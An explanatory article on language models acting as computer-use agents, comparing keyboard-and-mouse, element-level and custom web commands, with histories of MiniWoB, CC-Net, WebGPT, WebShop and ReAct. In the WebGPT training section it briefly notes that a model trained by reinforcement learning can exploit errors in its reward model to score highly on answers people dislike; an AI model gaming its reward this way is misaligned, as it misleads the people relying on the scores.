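# Language models as zero-shot agents for computer control: keyboard and mouse actions versus custom web commands

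## How a language model operates a computer

A language model acts as a computer-use agent when its output controls a computer. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, such as ordering a mug or renaming some files, and software turns the model's text into clicks, keystrokes or commands until the task is done. Before large language models, computer-use agents were mostly small networks that researchers trained directly on the tasks. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found the field moving from these specialised networks towards general pre-trained models.

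Designers have let these models act either through the keyboard and mouse, as people do, or by choosing from a short list of commands written for one purpose, such as "search" and "next page". Which set of actions serves a model better is a separate question from whether it can do the work from a prompt alone, without further training.

### The loop

A language model relies on surrounding software, called the harness, to press keys and perform other actions on a computer. The harness sends the model a task and an observation of the computer, such as a screenshot. The model returns an action as text, and the harness carries it out and sends back a new observation. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, calls this the "agent loop". OpenAI's *Computer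 use* and Google's *Computer use*, the equivalent guides for their models, describe the same cycle.

In symbols, let *q* be the task and *h* the history so far: every observation and action up to now, ending with the latest observation. The next action *a* is a draw from a probability distribution:

*a* ~ π(*a* | *q*, *h*)

The policy, π, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the task and the history. Here the policy is the language model together with its prompt. Many agents produce a line of reasoning or a plan before acting. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) represents this as a separate sampling step, after which the model samples an action that depends on the reasoning or plan.

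The history is always incomplete, because a screenshot shows the window in front but not everything else the computer is running. The history also grows quickly, since each screenshot or page of code takes up room in the model's limited input. Harnesses therefore trim it, for example by keeping all past actions but only the last two screenshots. The question-answering system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which was built on GPT-3, went further. It began each step with a fresh input, and the model's only memory was a written summary of the current state. Trimming is simple and usually harmless on short tasks, but an agent buying six items needs to remember which ones it has already added to the cart.

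The harness determines what input the model receives and which actions it can take, so a test score measures the model, harness and environment together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats these as separate parts because changing the available commands can change the results even when the model's weights stay the same.

### What the agent observes

A browser builds each web page from HTML code and stores it as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). An agent can read this code directly. Language models are trained on a lot of HTML, and the code often gives things plain names. But the code is also long, and it omits anything that exists only as an image. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) gave their agent only HTML. They had to exclude some tasks, including booking a flight, because the page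 code exceeded the model's input limit. The agent succeeded only 40% of the time at counting shapes drawn on a canvas.

The accessibility tree is a shorter text version of the interface, made for screen readers. It lists elements with their roles and names, so a shop's button might appear as `[1582] Add to Cart`. On the web it keeps most of the page's structure in much less space. It is less dependable for desktop programs. Sager and colleagues note that the Windows equivalent is often incomplete because older programs and different toolkits provide poor accessibility information or none at all.

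A screenshot works for anything a person could see, including programs with no readable code behind them. But the model has to locate things by sight, and small technical choices such as image size can affect where its clicks land. If the harness shrinks a 1920 by 1080 screen to 1280 by 720 before sending it, a click the model places at (640, 60) belongs at (960, 90) on the real screen, and the harness has to convert it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* ranks screenshot scaling above every other improvement a developer can make.

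Finally, an observation can be the output of a command, such as a list of files, an error message, or a table of products with prices, without any picture of the screen.

### What the agent can do

A custom command is an action designed for one purpose or site. The standard example is *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. Its agents had two types of action: `search[...]` with a query, available only on the search page, and `choose[...]` with the text of a button. Commands like these are compact and hard to format incorrectly, but someone has to write them, and the agent can do only what they allow.

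An element-level action names a part of the page, and software works out where to click. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of working replica websites for testing agents, numbers every element, so `click [1582]` presses the "Add to Cart" button above. Kim and colleagues used XPath, a notation for an element's address in the page tree, as in `clickxpath //*[@id="subbtn"]`. Their agent therefore never had to find a point on the screen for its "mouse clicks", which affects how far their results apply to using a computer as people do. Element-level actions were the most common kind in the agents Sager and colleagues reviewed.

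Coordinate-level actions are closer to using a real mouse. In *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with full desktop operating systems, an agent issues strings such as `click(300, 540)`, `write('text')` and `dragTo(x, y)`. These actions can reach any visible control and allow right-clicks, drags and clicks with a key held down.

The remaining kind is a call to a program that bypasses its screen, either through an application programming interface (API) or by a command typed into a command-line interface (CLI). The call explicitly specifies the operation and its arguments. As Zhu and Cai point out, the service can then check who is calling, reject malformed arguments and keep a record, all of which is harder when the same operation arrives as a series of clicks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to describe such tools to a model. Many programs do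 not offer such calls.

Whichever kind of action an agent uses, it has to turn an intention ("pick the blue one") into a valid action on the right element in the current state, which is called grounding. With a custom command, the model may only need to copy the word "blue", while with coordinates it has to find a small patch of colour and click on it. Some harnesses make this easier by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model can answer with a number.

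The categories overlap in practice. In an example from OpenAI, the gpt-6-astra model writes Python code that moves the mouse and presses the keys, so the coordinate-level control happens inside a programmatic call.

### One order, four ways

Suppose the task is to order a blue mug for under $15. The shop has the customer's address and card on file, and its "Buy" button places the order immediately. The action strings below follow the formats of WebShop, WebArena and OSWorld; the product, the numbers and the API are fictional.

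| Stage | Custom commands | Element-level | Coordinate-level | API calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | `search[blue mug]` | `type [31] [blue mug]`<br>`press [enter]` | `click(640, 60)`<br>`write('blue mug')`<br>`press('enter')` | `search_products(query='mug', colour='blue', max_price=15)` |
| Open the product | `choose[Stoneware Mug 12 oz]` | `click [214]` | `scroll(-200)`<br>`click(410, 520)` | |
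| Pick the colour | `choose[blue]` | `click [388]` | `click(880, 430)` | |
| Buy | `choose[Buy]` | `click [402]` | `click(905, 610)` | `place_order(id='M204', quantity=1)` |
| Actions | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

On a command line, the two API calls might become `shop search mug --colour blue --max-price 15` and `shop buy M204`. Only the actions in the last column apply the price limit automatically. In the other three columns, the model itself has to read the prices on the page and compare them with $15.

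The counts depend on how a step is defined. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current tools let a model return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. The seven coordinate-level actions could therefore fit into four exchanges with the model, one to search, one to scroll, one to open the product, and one to pick the colour and buy.

The short columns are also short because someone prepared their commands in advance. If the customer wants the mug sent to a different address, `search` and `choose` can't enter it in a form, and the fictional API would need another argument. The two agents that click and type need no new commands, provided the shop's page has a field for the address.

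### Click points and compounding errors

An agent that controls a mouse must choose an element and also locate it on the screen, and a near miss clicks something else or nothing. A 1920 by 1080 screen has 2,073,600 points the agent could click, while WebGPT had ten commands. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a button of 100 by 40 pixels offers 4,000 correct points and a command such as "search" accepts any query. Element-level actions fall in between, because on a page with 200 numbered elements the agent chooses among 200.

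Each additional step gives an agent another chance to fail. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent and none are repaired, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% reliability per step, a 10-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step task 36%. For the mug, the formula gives 96% for the two API calls, 92% for the four custom commands and 87% for the seven coordinate-level actions. These three figures assume that every kind of action is equally reliable, but there is little reason to expect that, and even a well-formed API call can order the wrong mug.

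Real agents differ from the formula in several ways, the most important being that they can correct mistakes. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first failed action and report the failure, so that the model can plan again. An agent that caught and undid half its mistakes would in effect be 99% reliable per step, and would finish about 60% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%. But some mistakes don't produce a failed action. If the agent clicks on the wrong mug, the click still succeeds, and the agent can detect the mistake only from its next observation, which may be too late if it has already clicked "Buy".

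Errors are also not independent. Xie and colleagues found that the agents they tested in 2024 tended to repeat the same action and could not cope with unexpected windows. An agent that keeps making the same wrong click is not correcting its mistake, and one that cannot handle a particular pop-up will probably fail wherever that pop-up appears. When errors cluster in this way, the formula can underestimate the average completion rate. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and is 96% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of 50-step tasks, with all of the failures in the harder half.

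Reliability can also decline as a task goes on. Kim and colleagues describe a number-guessing game in which their agent made a plan of more than 50 steps to try each digit in turn. It sometimes strayed from the plan partway through and could not recover, and it won 20% of the time. The formula gives a reason to care about the number of steps, but it does not predict how any particular agent will do.

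### What "zero-shot" means

A zero-shot agent attempts a task with no worked examples of that task in its prompt and no fine-tuning on it. A few-shot agent has a handful of worked examples in its prompt, but the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, here on demonstrations or rewards from computer tasks.

For the mug, a zero-shot prompt would contain the request, a description of the allowed actions and the current page. A few-shot prompt would also contain full records of earlier orders, such as one for a lamp and one for a towel. Fine-tuning would happen before the request arrived, perhaps on thousands of such records. A description of the action format can make a great difference, but it does not count as a worked example. Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model with only general pre-training could not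 use their browser because it had not learned the format of valid commands, so they collected about 6,000 human demonstrations to teach it. Kim and colleagues described the valid formats in the prompt. They also included two to three demonstrations per task, so their agent is few-shot by the definitions above, although the paper calls its method zero-shot in places.

The term "zero-shot" is ambiguous in another way, which has become more serious over time. OpenAI states that its gpt-5.4 model "includes new training for this kind of work", meaning operating software through its interface. A developer who sends that model the mug order with no example is using it zero-shot, even though the model has been trained to use computers. Its success would show that users need not supply demonstrations for each new task, but not that general training on text is enough to make a model competent with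 a screen. Outsiders seldom know which sites and programs a company used in training, so it can be hard to tell whether a task is new to the model. Interpreting any "zero-shot" result therefore requires knowing both what was in the prompt and what the model was trained on.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues claimed that WebGPT and WebShop relied on a handful of custom commands, so they were limited in scope and did not work on general computer tasks, which require keystrokes and mouse clicks. Kim and colleagues argued that their own approach could take on open-ended tasks at scale by prompting a model to click and type, without fine-tuning.

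## 2017 to 2022: keyboard and mouse agents trained on demonstrations and rewards

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which agents carried out web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The agents were neural networks that learned from recordings of people doing the tasks and from rewards for finishing them, not from prompts.

### MiniWoB and MiniWoB++

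The platform's test set, MiniWoB, consists of synthetic web pages measuring 160 by 210 pixels. Each page comes with a written instruction and a program that checks the result and gives a reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended the public version, which then had 80 tasks. The additions, called MiniWoB++, included longer tasks, instructions that used synonyms for the words on the page, and forms whose layout changed between attempts.

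In one task, the agent sees an email inbox and an instruction such as "Find the email by Ilka and forward it to Krista". A perfect agent needs at most four steps. In `click-checkboxes-large`, the agent must tick 5 to 12 specified boxes and then click "Submit", which takes up to 13 steps. In `book-flight`, the agent must complete a flight booking form, and the task has more than 1.9 billion possible versions.

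These simple-looking tasks were hard for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Liu and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each attempt, +1 for a completed task and −1 for anything else. An agent that forwarded the right email to the wrong person therefore got the same −1 as one that clicked at random. Until an agent succeeds by luck, it has nothing to learn from. If a page has 20 elements and only one is right at each of four steps, random clicking succeeds on average once in 20⁴, or 160,000, attempts, and less often if the task also requires typing.

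Random actions are much less likely to earn a reward on real pages. Liu and colleagues also used a copy of an Alaska Airlines search form, which had over 200 elements and required at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent's chance of earning any positive reward was below 10⁻²⁰, even though the task gave partial credit for correct fields once the agent had filled in all the required ones.

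The usual remedy was to start with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did in the same situation. This worked badly with few demonstrations. Liu and colleagues found that an agent trained by cloning and then by reinforcement learning often clicked "Submit" before ticking all the boxes. They thought this was probably because every demonstration included "Submit", while the boxes varied. The agent also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box, and it scored 0% on `click-checkboxes-large`.

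They solved this by using demonstrations to limit what the agent tried. Their software derived patterns from a recording of someone forwarding an email, such as "click an email title, click a 'Forward' button, type into a textbox, click a 'Send' button". The agent explored only actions that fitted a pattern, so it found rewards much more often. They then used its successes to train a separate network that did not have to follow the patterns. With 10 demonstrations per task, this network scored 84% on `click-checkboxes-large` and 99% on the inbox task.

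These results relied on a narrower set of actions. The agent could only click a named page element or type a string copied from the instruction, and Liu and colleagues kept only the 40 public MiniWoB tasks that such actions could complete. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2019) replaced human demonstrations with smaller, synthetic instructions for the agent to practise on. Their agent reached 100% success on several difficult tasks. Both methods made rewards easier to find, but neither showed that an agent could learn to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard across the whole benchmark.

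### CC-Net

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) returned to the original combination of behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning, with far more data. Their agent, CC-Net, received an image of the page, the instruction, and a list of the page's DOM elements with details such as text and position. It was not a pre-trained language model. It had a vocabulary of 370 words and represented all others with numeric codes.

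At each step CC-Net chose one of ten actions. Seven were mouse actions: move, click, double-click, press, release, scroll up and scroll down. It could also press a key or a shortcut such as Ctrl+C, enter a string of text, or do nothing. It moved the mouse by coordinates, choosing one of 2,601 positions on a 51 by 51 grid laid over the page, each covering roughly 3 by 4 pixels. To enter text, however, it only had to choose a string from a list supplied by the environment, which contained the text that the task's fields required. The list was meant to spare it from having to learn to write using only occasional rewards.

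They recorded over 2.4 million demonstrations by 77 people on 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, about 6,300 hours in all. That works out at some 23,000 demonstrations per task, lasting nine or ten seconds each. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours. After removing failed attempts, Humphreys and colleagues trained CC-Net on all the tasks together, using cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time:

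*L* = *L*_BC + *L*_RL

Here *L* is the loss that training minimizes. *L*_BC is high when the network gives a low probability to the action the person took, and *L*_RL pushes the network towards actions that earn rewards. The two terms have equal weight.

CC-Net matched the human average across the benchmark, and both scored close to 100% on most tasks. The table shows the exceptions, along with the scores of a version that Humphreys and colleagues trained by cloning alone. A score of 100 means success every time.

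| Task | People | CC-Net | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a given name and password | 96 | 100 | 0 |
| Handle a message in an inbox | 96 | 100 | 9 |
| Book a flight | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 87 | 71 | 0 |
| Copy and paste text | 94 | 79 | 4 |
| Click on moving items | 18 | 88 | 13 |
| Find and delete a file in a Unix terminal | 88 | 0 | 0 |

People probably struggled with the moving items because of network delay, so CC-Net's lead there is little evidence of skill. The researchers could not explain why CC-Net failed in the terminal, since it managed other tasks that required pressing individual keys. It also scored zero on a game of repeating a sequence of button presses. It saw the screen only about twice a second and often missed one of the presses.

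CC-Net's "human-level" result applies to tasks it had trained on. Each test used new names, dates and other details on familiar types of page. With the same amount of practice on each task, one agent trained on all 104 tasks did much better than separate agents trained on one task each, which is some evidence that skills carried over between tasks. This gives reason to expect faster learning on a new page, but Humphreys and colleagues did not test CC-Net on pages it had never practised.

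### Taking away the page code and the text list

Humphreys and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the DOM, performance fell by 75%. Removing the image reduced performance much less, even on tasks with shapes drawn on a canvas, because MiniWoB++ also describes those shapes in the page code. Although CC-Net moved a mouse as a person does, it relied mainly on text that a person never sees. The researchers acknowledged that other programs would not offer such convenient code and that CC-Net needed to get better at working from pixels.

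Removing the prepared list of text hurt CC-Net's performance less than the researchers expected. The agent could still fill in forms because it had learned from the human recordings to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box. No one had to write a "copy from the instruction" command. But this method works only when the exact words are already on the screen, so it would not help an agent that had to compose a reply to an email.

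In another test, the researchers replaced mouse and keyboard control with two element-level actions, clicking a chosen DOM element and entering text into one. This version did worse than the original and could not drag, highlight text or click a particular point on a canvas. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human recordings contained mouse movements that this version could not copy, and the researchers had not tuned the system for element-level actions. Adding the DOM actions to mouse and keyboard control brought no improvement.

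### The case for the mouse and keyboard

Humphreys and colleagues gave several reasons for having agents use the same controls as people. The most practical was that any recording of a person at work can then serve as a training example without translation. They also pointed out that many MiniWoB++ tasks need clicks or drags that DOM actions cannot perform, and that a DOM action can operate an element that is not visible. They expected mouse and keyboard skills to transfer better to software outside the browser and to pages without a compact DOM.

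Their results support the first two arguments, at least on this benchmark. The argument about transfer was a hypothesis, and CC-Net was a weak test of it because the agent depended so heavily on the DOM. An agent that needs page code to decide where to click cannot use a mouse effectively in a program that doesn't provide that code.

The case for keyboard and mouse actions also has to be weighed against the training data used. Liu and colleagues got high scores on many tasks from 10 demonstrations each, using element-level actions. CC-Net covered many more kinds of task, including drags and text selection, but used over two thousand times as many demonstrations per task. Some of that difference comes from the training method, so it can't all be attributed to mouse control.

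### WebN-T5

Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the need for training data by starting from a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on 12,000 public MiniWoB demonstrations. The resulting agent, WebN-T5, took the instruction, its past actions and the raw HTML as one piece of text and produced an action on a numbered element, such as `{action: click, ref: 6}`.

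The largest version of WebN-T5, with 3 billion parameters, completed 51.8% of attempts across 48 tasks. It beat the cloning-only version of CC-Net by 16 percentage points while using 192 times less data. The gain was greatest on tasks with several steps or typed text. For example, WebN-T5 logged in 82% of the time, while the cloning-only CC-Net never did. WebN-T5 still fell far short of the full CC-Net, and it scored zero on booking a flight.

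WebN-T5 had language pre-training and, unlike CC-Net, did not have to aim a mouse, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pre-training. Gur and colleagues tested that effect by training the same network on the same demonstrations without any earlier training on text. This version scored 11.1%, and its answers were often not valid actions. Pre-training on text therefore made a large difference to how much an agent could learn from a few thousand examples, even though T5's original training data included no HTML.

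Gur and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, but on the simpler problem of labelling an element of a page as, say, an email or password field. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, one example of each category. It was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a fine-tuned T5 180 times smaller.

Much of PaLM's poor performance when prompted had little to do with understanding the page. It often gave a reasonable answer in the wrong words, such as "name_first" for "first_name", and many of the examples did not fit within its input limit. When the researchers mapped its answers to the official labels and stripped unneeded code from the examples, its accuracy rose to 64.2% with no change to the model. They did not report testing a prompted model on the MiniWoB tasks themselves.

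### Data as the main requirement

By the end of 2022, the results suggested that general computer control needed a lot of task data. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts had mainly lacked a large enough human dataset. With a thousandth of their data, about six hours, CC-Net did no better than with reinforcement learning alone, and its scores were still rising with all 2.4 million demonstrations. They considered the data affordable because it was a one-time cost and the dataset was far smaller than those used to train language models. That is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but an agent for all the software people use might repeatedly need new recordings.

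Gur and colleagues were more optimistic about using less data, though their agent failed about half the time. Later work raised success rates much higher by fine-tuning better models on more demonstrations. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) reports that a version of WebN-T5 scored 48.4% on 56 tasks. A newer model, HTML-T5, scored 18.7 points higher with the same 12,000 demonstrations, and reached 85.6% with 347,000. Furuta, Lee and colleagues reported 94.2% for another fine-tuned model, WebGUM, after increasing both its size and its training data.

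These results showed that more task data helped models of this kind, but not that every model would need it. Kim and colleagues soon got high scores on MiniWoB++ with a handful of examples in a prompt.

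## 2021 to 2022: WebGPT, WebShop and small sets of web commands

While Humphreys and colleagues were teaching CC-Net to move a mouse, two other groups gave language models a short list of text commands. OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, searched the web to answer questions. WebShop, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2022, had agents buy products in a simulated store. Both groups fine-tuned their main agents, so neither was zero-shot. Later in 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google found that a large model given one worked example could use WebShop's commands and do better than the trained agents.

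### WebGPT's text browser

WebGPT answered open-ended questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues built a browser for it that showed web pages as text and accepted ten commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `Search <query>` | Sends the query to the Bing search engine and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link <link ID>` | Opens the link with that number |
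| `Find in page: <text>` | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote: <text>` | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| `Scrolled down <1, 2, 3>` | Scrolls down one, two or three times |
| `Scrolled up <1, 2, 3>` | Scrolls up one, two or three times |
| `Top` | Returns to the top of the page |
| `Back` | Returns to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
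| `End: <Nonsense, Controversial>` | Stops browsing without an answer |

If the model wrote anything other than a listed command, the harness ignored it but still counted it towards the action limit, which was 100 in the main tests. Kim and colleagues gave "Search" and "Next Page" as examples of the custom commands in WebGPT and WebShop, but only WebShop has a "next page" button. WebGPT had no such command and scrolled instead.

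When the model followed a link, the harness fetched the page's HTML, reduced it to the main text and numbered the links. It replaced each image with its written description, if it had one, and converted PDF files to plain text. It also removed links to Reddit and Quora, so that the model could not copy existing answers, and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

Nakano and colleagues show what the model received partway through a question about crows:

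| Part of the observation | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts? |
| Quotes | A sentence from a birdwatching site about crows giving gifts to people |
| Past actions | Searched "how to train crows to bring you gifts", opened a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoted from it, went back |
| Title | The search results page for that query |
| Scrollbar | 0 - 11 |
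| Text | Numbered links to the results, each with an extract |
| Actions left | 96 |

The model then had to write its next command. It could open the top result, a guide to making friends with crows, by writing only `Clicked on link 0`.

### From quotes to an answer

This summary was the model's only memory between steps, so it lost any text it had not quoted once it left the page. Browsing ended when the model gave an "End" command, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its quotes. The harness then gave the model the question and the numbered quotes, without the pages they came from, and the model wrote its answer.

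In one finished example, the model was asked why society treats certain words as "bad". It collected five passages from three websites: three from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from the University of Virginia and one from the language-learning company Babbel. Its one-paragraph answer cited the second passage for the point that no one reason covers every word, since each has its own history and its meaning varies between cultures. It then cited the third for the point that such words tend to concern bodily functions or insults to a group of people. Both points closely paraphrase the radio station's page, and the answer did not cite the other two websites.

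A person using the same browser wrote a longer answer that covered the history of particular slurs and cited a psychology site and Dictionary.com. The top-voted answer on Reddit just recommended a podcast.

### Four training methods

Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used four methods to improve them.

The researchers first used behaviour cloning, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the commands that contractors gave while answering questions through a graphical version of the text browser.

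The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate network that scores an answer with its references. Contractors compared pairs of answers to the same question, and training adjusted the scores to predict which answer they would prefer:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. People should be equally likely to prefer either answer if the scores are equal, and should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time if it leads by one point.

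Reinforcement learning had the cloned model browse and answer new questions, and made it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original cloned model. Without one, a model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model and get high scores for answers that people do not like.

Rejection sampling needed no further training. The model attempted the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the system returned the answer with the highest reward-model score.

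Rejection sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learning model's answer. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggested that repeated attempts let the system visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found. They also thought that reinforcement learning might have exploited the reward model's errors more. Their best system therefore used cloning and rejection sampling, without reinforcement learning. A single answer could take 6,400 actions, since the system made 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each.

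WebGPT also took a lot of human work. The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons, at about 10 minutes each. The total is about 5,100 hours, not far below the 6,300 hours of recordings used to train CC-Net. About 70% of the time went to judging answers. Teaching the model to operate the browser took less time, as one might expect with only ten commands.

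### What people thought of the answers

On ELI5 questions, raters preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence of human-level use of the browser. That is a reasonable description of the whole system, but it made 64 attempts at each question to the person's one. If preferences add up as the reward model's scale assumes, a single attempt by the cloned model would have won only about 37% of the time.

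WebGPT's answers beat Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new raters who had not seen their detailed criteria. They put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators. Reddit users often write short, low-effort replies, such as the podcast recommendation that WebGPT's answer was compared with.

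OpenAI also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions meant to draw out common misconceptions. The best system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures but still fell short of people. GPT-3 could score well on truth alone by avoiding the question. With a prompt that encouraged caution, its largest version replied "I have no comment" 49% of the time. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. It sensibly replied that you might cut yourself if you smash a mirror, but it also claimed, when asked about wishes made in dreams, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. OpenAI attributed part of the gap with people to the model's use of unreliable sources.

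Browsing also helped with trivia. GPT-3 answered 58.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and 69.5% when it could also read WebGPT's output. The commands helped the model find suitable pages, but not decide whether to believe them.

### WebShop's store

Yao and colleagues wanted an environment that used realistic language and could score agents automatically. They stocked WebShop with 1.18 million fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food products copied from Amazon, and paid people to write 12,087 shopping instructions. The instructions average about 16 words, and each describes a product without giving its full title.

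The store has four types of page: search, results, item and item details. An agent uses `search[...]` on the search page and `choose[...]` on the others. It can choose a product, an option such as a size or colour, the next or previous page of results, or a product's description. It can also go back, return to the search page or choose "Buy", which ends the attempt.

Each search returns the top 50 products, ten to a page. The search engine matches words, so the results depend on how the query is phrased. When the researchers entered the instruction as the query, the product it described appeared on the first page about a third of the time and was missing from all five pages more than half the time. Other products could still meet the request, and the scoring allowed for that.

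### The reward formula

WebShop scores each purchase by how much of the instruction it satisfies:

*r* = *r*_type × (*a* + *o* + *p*) / (*A* + *O* + 1)

*A* is the number of attributes the instruction asks for, and *a* is the number of those that the purchased product has. *O* and *o* are the same counts for options, such as colour. *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The multiplier *r*_type lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the purchased product's title has little in common with that of the product the instruction was written for.

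One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than $90. The store records this as two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", and one option, the colour. With the price, there are four things to get right. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof pair in the right colour for $75, but the store has not labelled them as soft-soled. If the type multiplier is 1, the reward is

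*r* = 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

If the agent also fails to select the colour, the reward falls to 0.5. If it buys a waterproof black-and-blue phone case for $20, it again gets three of the four things right, but a type multiplier of 0.1 would reduce the reward to 0.075.

WebShop reports a score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and a success rate, which is the share of attempts that earn the full reward of 1. All three purchases in the example count as failures, although the first might satisfy the customer.

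WebShop's automatic scoring is strict about wording. When the researchers rescored 100 purchases by skilled human shoppers, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight", the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. Reported success rates therefore probably understate how often shoppers bought something suitable.

### Trained agents and human shoppers

The simplest agent always searched for the whole instruction and bought the first result. The imitation agent used two language models fine-tuned on 1,012 recordings of people shopping. BART, which generates text, wrote the search query. BERT, which reads text but does not generate it, scored every button on the page. A third agent was the imitation agent with further training by reinforcement learning, which changed how it chose buttons but not how it wrote queries.

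Yao and colleagues tested these agents on 500 new instructions in WebShop. They also tried the agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using a sample of 100 of those instructions.

| Shopper | WebShop score | WebShop success | Amazon success | eBay success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
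| People, average | 75.5 | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |
| People, most skilled group | 82.1 | 59.6% | – | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score without improving the success rate. After this training, the agent visited an average of 4.8 pages per attempt, down from 9.4, and chose the right options less often. One customer wanted white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A person searched, looked at a product, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", selected the size and colour and earned the full reward in eight actions. The trained agent searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened one product and bought it without selecting any options, earning a reward of 0.2 in three actions.

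The agents had more trouble choosing products than searching for them. One test used an artificial shopper that had access to the hidden reward and could try every result with every combination of options. It succeeded 85.4% of the time even when its query was just the text of the instruction. Suitable products were therefore usually in the results, but the agents failed to pick them or to set the right options.

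The human figure of 59.6% fairly measures how these paid workers performed, but careful people could do better. The best worker succeeded 69.5% of the time, and the worst in the skilled group only 10%. Yao and colleagues blamed impatience for many of the failures, since less successful workers often bought the first product that looked about right.

### Moving to Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues called the test on real shops "zero-shot" because they did not train the agents further for Amazon or eBay. They had already trained the agents on WebShop, so the term means something different here than it does for an agent that works from a prompt alone.

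The trained agents' success rates fell only slightly on Amazon and by about eight percentage points on eBay, which is encouraging because the catalogues and search engines were different. The imitation agent beat the fixed rule by 14 points on eBay but by only eight on Amazon, where better search results doubled the rule's success rate to 19%. The lead on Amazon could be chance, because the test used only 100 instructions.

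The agents operated both sites through the researchers' software, which read each real page, rewrote it in WebShop's format and worked out which WebShop commands applied. When the agent searched or opened a product, the software converted the command into a web address on the real site and requested that page. When the agent selected an option or "bought" something, the software only recorded the choice, so no order was placed. The agents could transfer between shops because someone had written a small translation program for each one, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could cope with an unfamiliar interface.

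### ReAct: one example instead of training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on WebShop without training it on the task. The prompt included one worked example of a shopping trip, so the agent was few-shot rather than zero-shot. Shunyu Yao also co-led the WebShop project.

ReAct is short for "reasoning and acting". Besides its ordinary actions, the agent can write a thought, which has no effect on the store but stays in the model's input for later steps. In symbols, if *A* is the set of actions and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from

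*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

On WebShop, the model might write a thought noting that an ottoman comes in the right size and colour and so seems worth buying. It decides when to write a thought.

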